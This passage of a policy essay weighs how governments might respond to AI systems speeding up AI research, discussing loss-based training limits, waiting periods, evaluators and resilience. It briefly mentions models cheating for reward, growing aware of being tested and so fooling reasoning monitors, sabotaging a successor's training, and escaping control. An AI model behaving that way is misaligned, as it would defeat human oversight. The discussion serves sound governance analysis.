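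METR's reviews of Anthropic's reasoning show why a company shouldn't settle that by itself. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of automated research. It found the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR also found that the argument had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation, which is what the doubling threshold is about. Anthropic had also made a smaller error by counting a missing survey answer as a "no".

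This kind of oversight is also slow. METR's later assessment of the company's speed-up took 11 weeks, and a company working at double speed makes 22 weeks of ordinary progress in that time.

The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026 covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track of progress. AISI's main worry is that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. It adds that as AI does more of the research, each generation of systems has more influence on the next. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, grew out of a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation would go. It also tries to identify evidence that could settle the disagreement.

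The disputes over Anthropic suggest that the most useful records for a government would be a dated log of which research decisions people still make, how computing power is divided between AI agents and experiments, and any trials in which staff work without AI. Benchmark scores alone would be much less useful.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

Measuring the self-improvement loop doesn't slow it down. In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Two months later, he proposed a way to set a limit.

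Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models become more capable and more aware of being tested.

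OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. Getting from 0.76 to that range takes about five to six months at the pace of 2026, compared with roughly three to three and a half years at the pace of 2022 through 2025. A limit that would have left enough time to negotiate a treaty at the earlier pace would therefore leave too little at the 2026 pace.

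One clear advantage of basing limits on loss rather than compute is that loss falls when methods improve as well as when training runs grow. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR staff member who prefers loss for this reason. It also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit can therefore stop a company at a known loss without anyone knowing which abilities would appear at a slightly lower one.

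OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but loss per token is harder to compare across companies. Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens per word, so each token is easier to predict (Davidmanheim, 2026). Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 400. A model that cuts the page into 500 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while one that cuts it into 600 has a loss of 0.67, which is already past the range Pachocki is worried about. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same text would fix this, and OpenAI's staff quickly replied that such adjustments are easy.

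Kaplan, of Anthropic, raised the more serious objection that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," Kaplan warned in a post. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores, so it can teach a model to get them by cheating. The limit would also not cover the capabilities models gain from reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

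Lorica mentions another of Anthropic's objections, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the stronger argument that if research continues while training stops, improvements will pile up and the first company to resume will leap ahead. Somebody could also steal the improvements and keep training without a pause. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use, or delay their use of new models.

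### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to delay the use of new models in research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are capable of deception and of attacking computers, so researchers could use the extra time to study real cases. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

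The essay's first step is to have outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this. The next step is for companies to agree on the pace of progress, but Amodei concedes that some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competitors aren't normally allowed to agree to hold back a product.

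*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Under the speed limit, which is the novel part, a company that trained a model much stronger than its predecessors would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

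The comparison holds, at least in a simple version of the growth model. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, ten doublings of software efficiency take 17 months, and each is shorter than the one before. Suppose every doubling needs a new model, and all research stops for two months between doublings. The nine waits add 18 months, so the ten doublings take 35. More importantly, the waits don't shrink as research speeds up, so each doubling now takes at least two months and the loop can never reach the point where efficiency becomes infinite.

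But staff would continue their research with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) adds the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model and finds that it delays superintelligence by about four months. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about six months, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

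Anthropic has started with much less than it proposes to require by law. It will wait 14 days, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock find that this delays superintelligence by 37 days. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

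The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. The six waits would then total twelve weeks. Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down slightly when the only safe choice is to stop. The criticism is fair if the critical level is close. A short wait could still be useful practice, because it would show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and whether an evaluator can verify that it has done so.

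### Who gains from the rules

Other critics think Amodei is asking for too much, or is the wrong person to ask for it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Big companies can gain from rules that also bind them, because a giant company can easily afford audits and risk assessments that might put a start-up out of business.

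The charge that Amodei is seeking protection fits some parts of his plan better than others. A waiting period most hurts the company whose new model is furthest ahead, and a law can exempt small developers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further than any federal law and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply, which somebody seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for.

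*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) puts the conflict of interest more simply: even if Amodei is sincere, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he proposed slowing down. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. According to the Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's call for shared safety standards doesn't name any outside verifier. The sensible answer to both critics is for governments to set the thresholds and choose the evaluators, regardless of who first suggested them.

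Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, oppose limits on development altogether. They argue for resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. An email provider can filter fraudulent messages without controlling which model wrote them. Hospitals can patch their software and keep backups. Limits on who may build powerful AI would also leave a few companies in control of it, and a single flaw or theft could then do more damage.

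The argument for resilience is strong if adoption takes decades, because defenders have time to find and fix weaknesses. It also holds for harms that other countries' models could cause anyway. It is weaker if capability grows a great deal within a few months, since a hospital can't replace its computers that quickly. Resilience also does little against a failure inside an AI company, such as a system that sabotages its successor's training.

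### The cost of acting on the wrong model

Each kind of rule fails in its own way if the world turns out differently.

| Policy | If specialised systems prevail | If general systems improve by steps | If AI improves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules by use and sector | They fit well but miss gradual changes across sectors | Agencies repeat each other's tests, and none is responsible for the whole model | They apply too late, when new systems reach the market |
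| Rules for general models at release | Many important systems fall below the threshold | They fit well if regulators revise them quickly | They miss months of internal use |
| Limits on using AI for AI research | They delay useful tools and are hard to enforce across many suppliers | They cost months of progress and may entrench the leaders | They buy time, if they are strict enough |

Some of these errors would be much easier to undo than others. A government can repeal a needless waiting period, though that doesn't undo the harm to patients who have already waited an extra four months for a new medicine. If a superintelligence escaped control, nobody could bring it back under control.

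Not every limit is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit delays progress enough to lose 1 unit of benefits, and that a runaway loop without a limit would do 100 units of expected harm. If the limit prevents 5 per cent of that harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of a runaway loop is above 20 per cent. If it prevents only 1 per cent, it merely breaks even when a runaway loop is certain. The debate over Amodei's plan is mostly about how likely a runaway loop is, but the result depends equally on how much harm, if any, a four-month delay would prevent.

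Strict licences for a handful of laboratories might be right if one of them is about to build a superintelligence. Otherwise, they would help to create the oligopoly and concentrated power that Dafoe warns about in his other perspectives.

### Measures that suit all three models

Some measures cost little and help under all three models. Companies could report serious incidents, including those during testing. Laws could protect employees who report dangers. Better security would make trained models harder to steal, whether the thief wants a tool for fraud or a head start in AI research. Screening DNA orders and fixing security flaws in software also help against human criminals.

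Regular reports on how much AI contributes to AI research belong in the same group. Hyperdimensional argues that automated research deserves targeted policy even if it only speeds up progress somewhat, and starts with measures that would reveal more about it. The reports would give the public its earliest warning if the self-improvement loop speeds up, and if the loop fades, they would have been a small burden that avoided stricter rules.

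A government could also pass a limit now that takes effect only when specified evidence appears. For example, a 90-day wait might become compulsory once independent evaluators find that AI alone has doubled a company's pace. Under the other two models, the rule would probably never apply. But the evaluators would need access that companies could not withdraw, and the law would have to specify the baseline and what happens if the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

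Dafoe advised spreading effort across all the perspectives and investing in people more than in plans. Dafoe expects almost any detailed plan for international control of AI to fail if it is written many years in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped physicists such as Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But the attempts at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details that Wells could not have known, including the negotiators' personalities. Governments that employ people who understand both the technology and the diplomacy will be able to change course when the evidence changes. Those people take years to train, so governments need to start hiring before anyone has shown which model is right.
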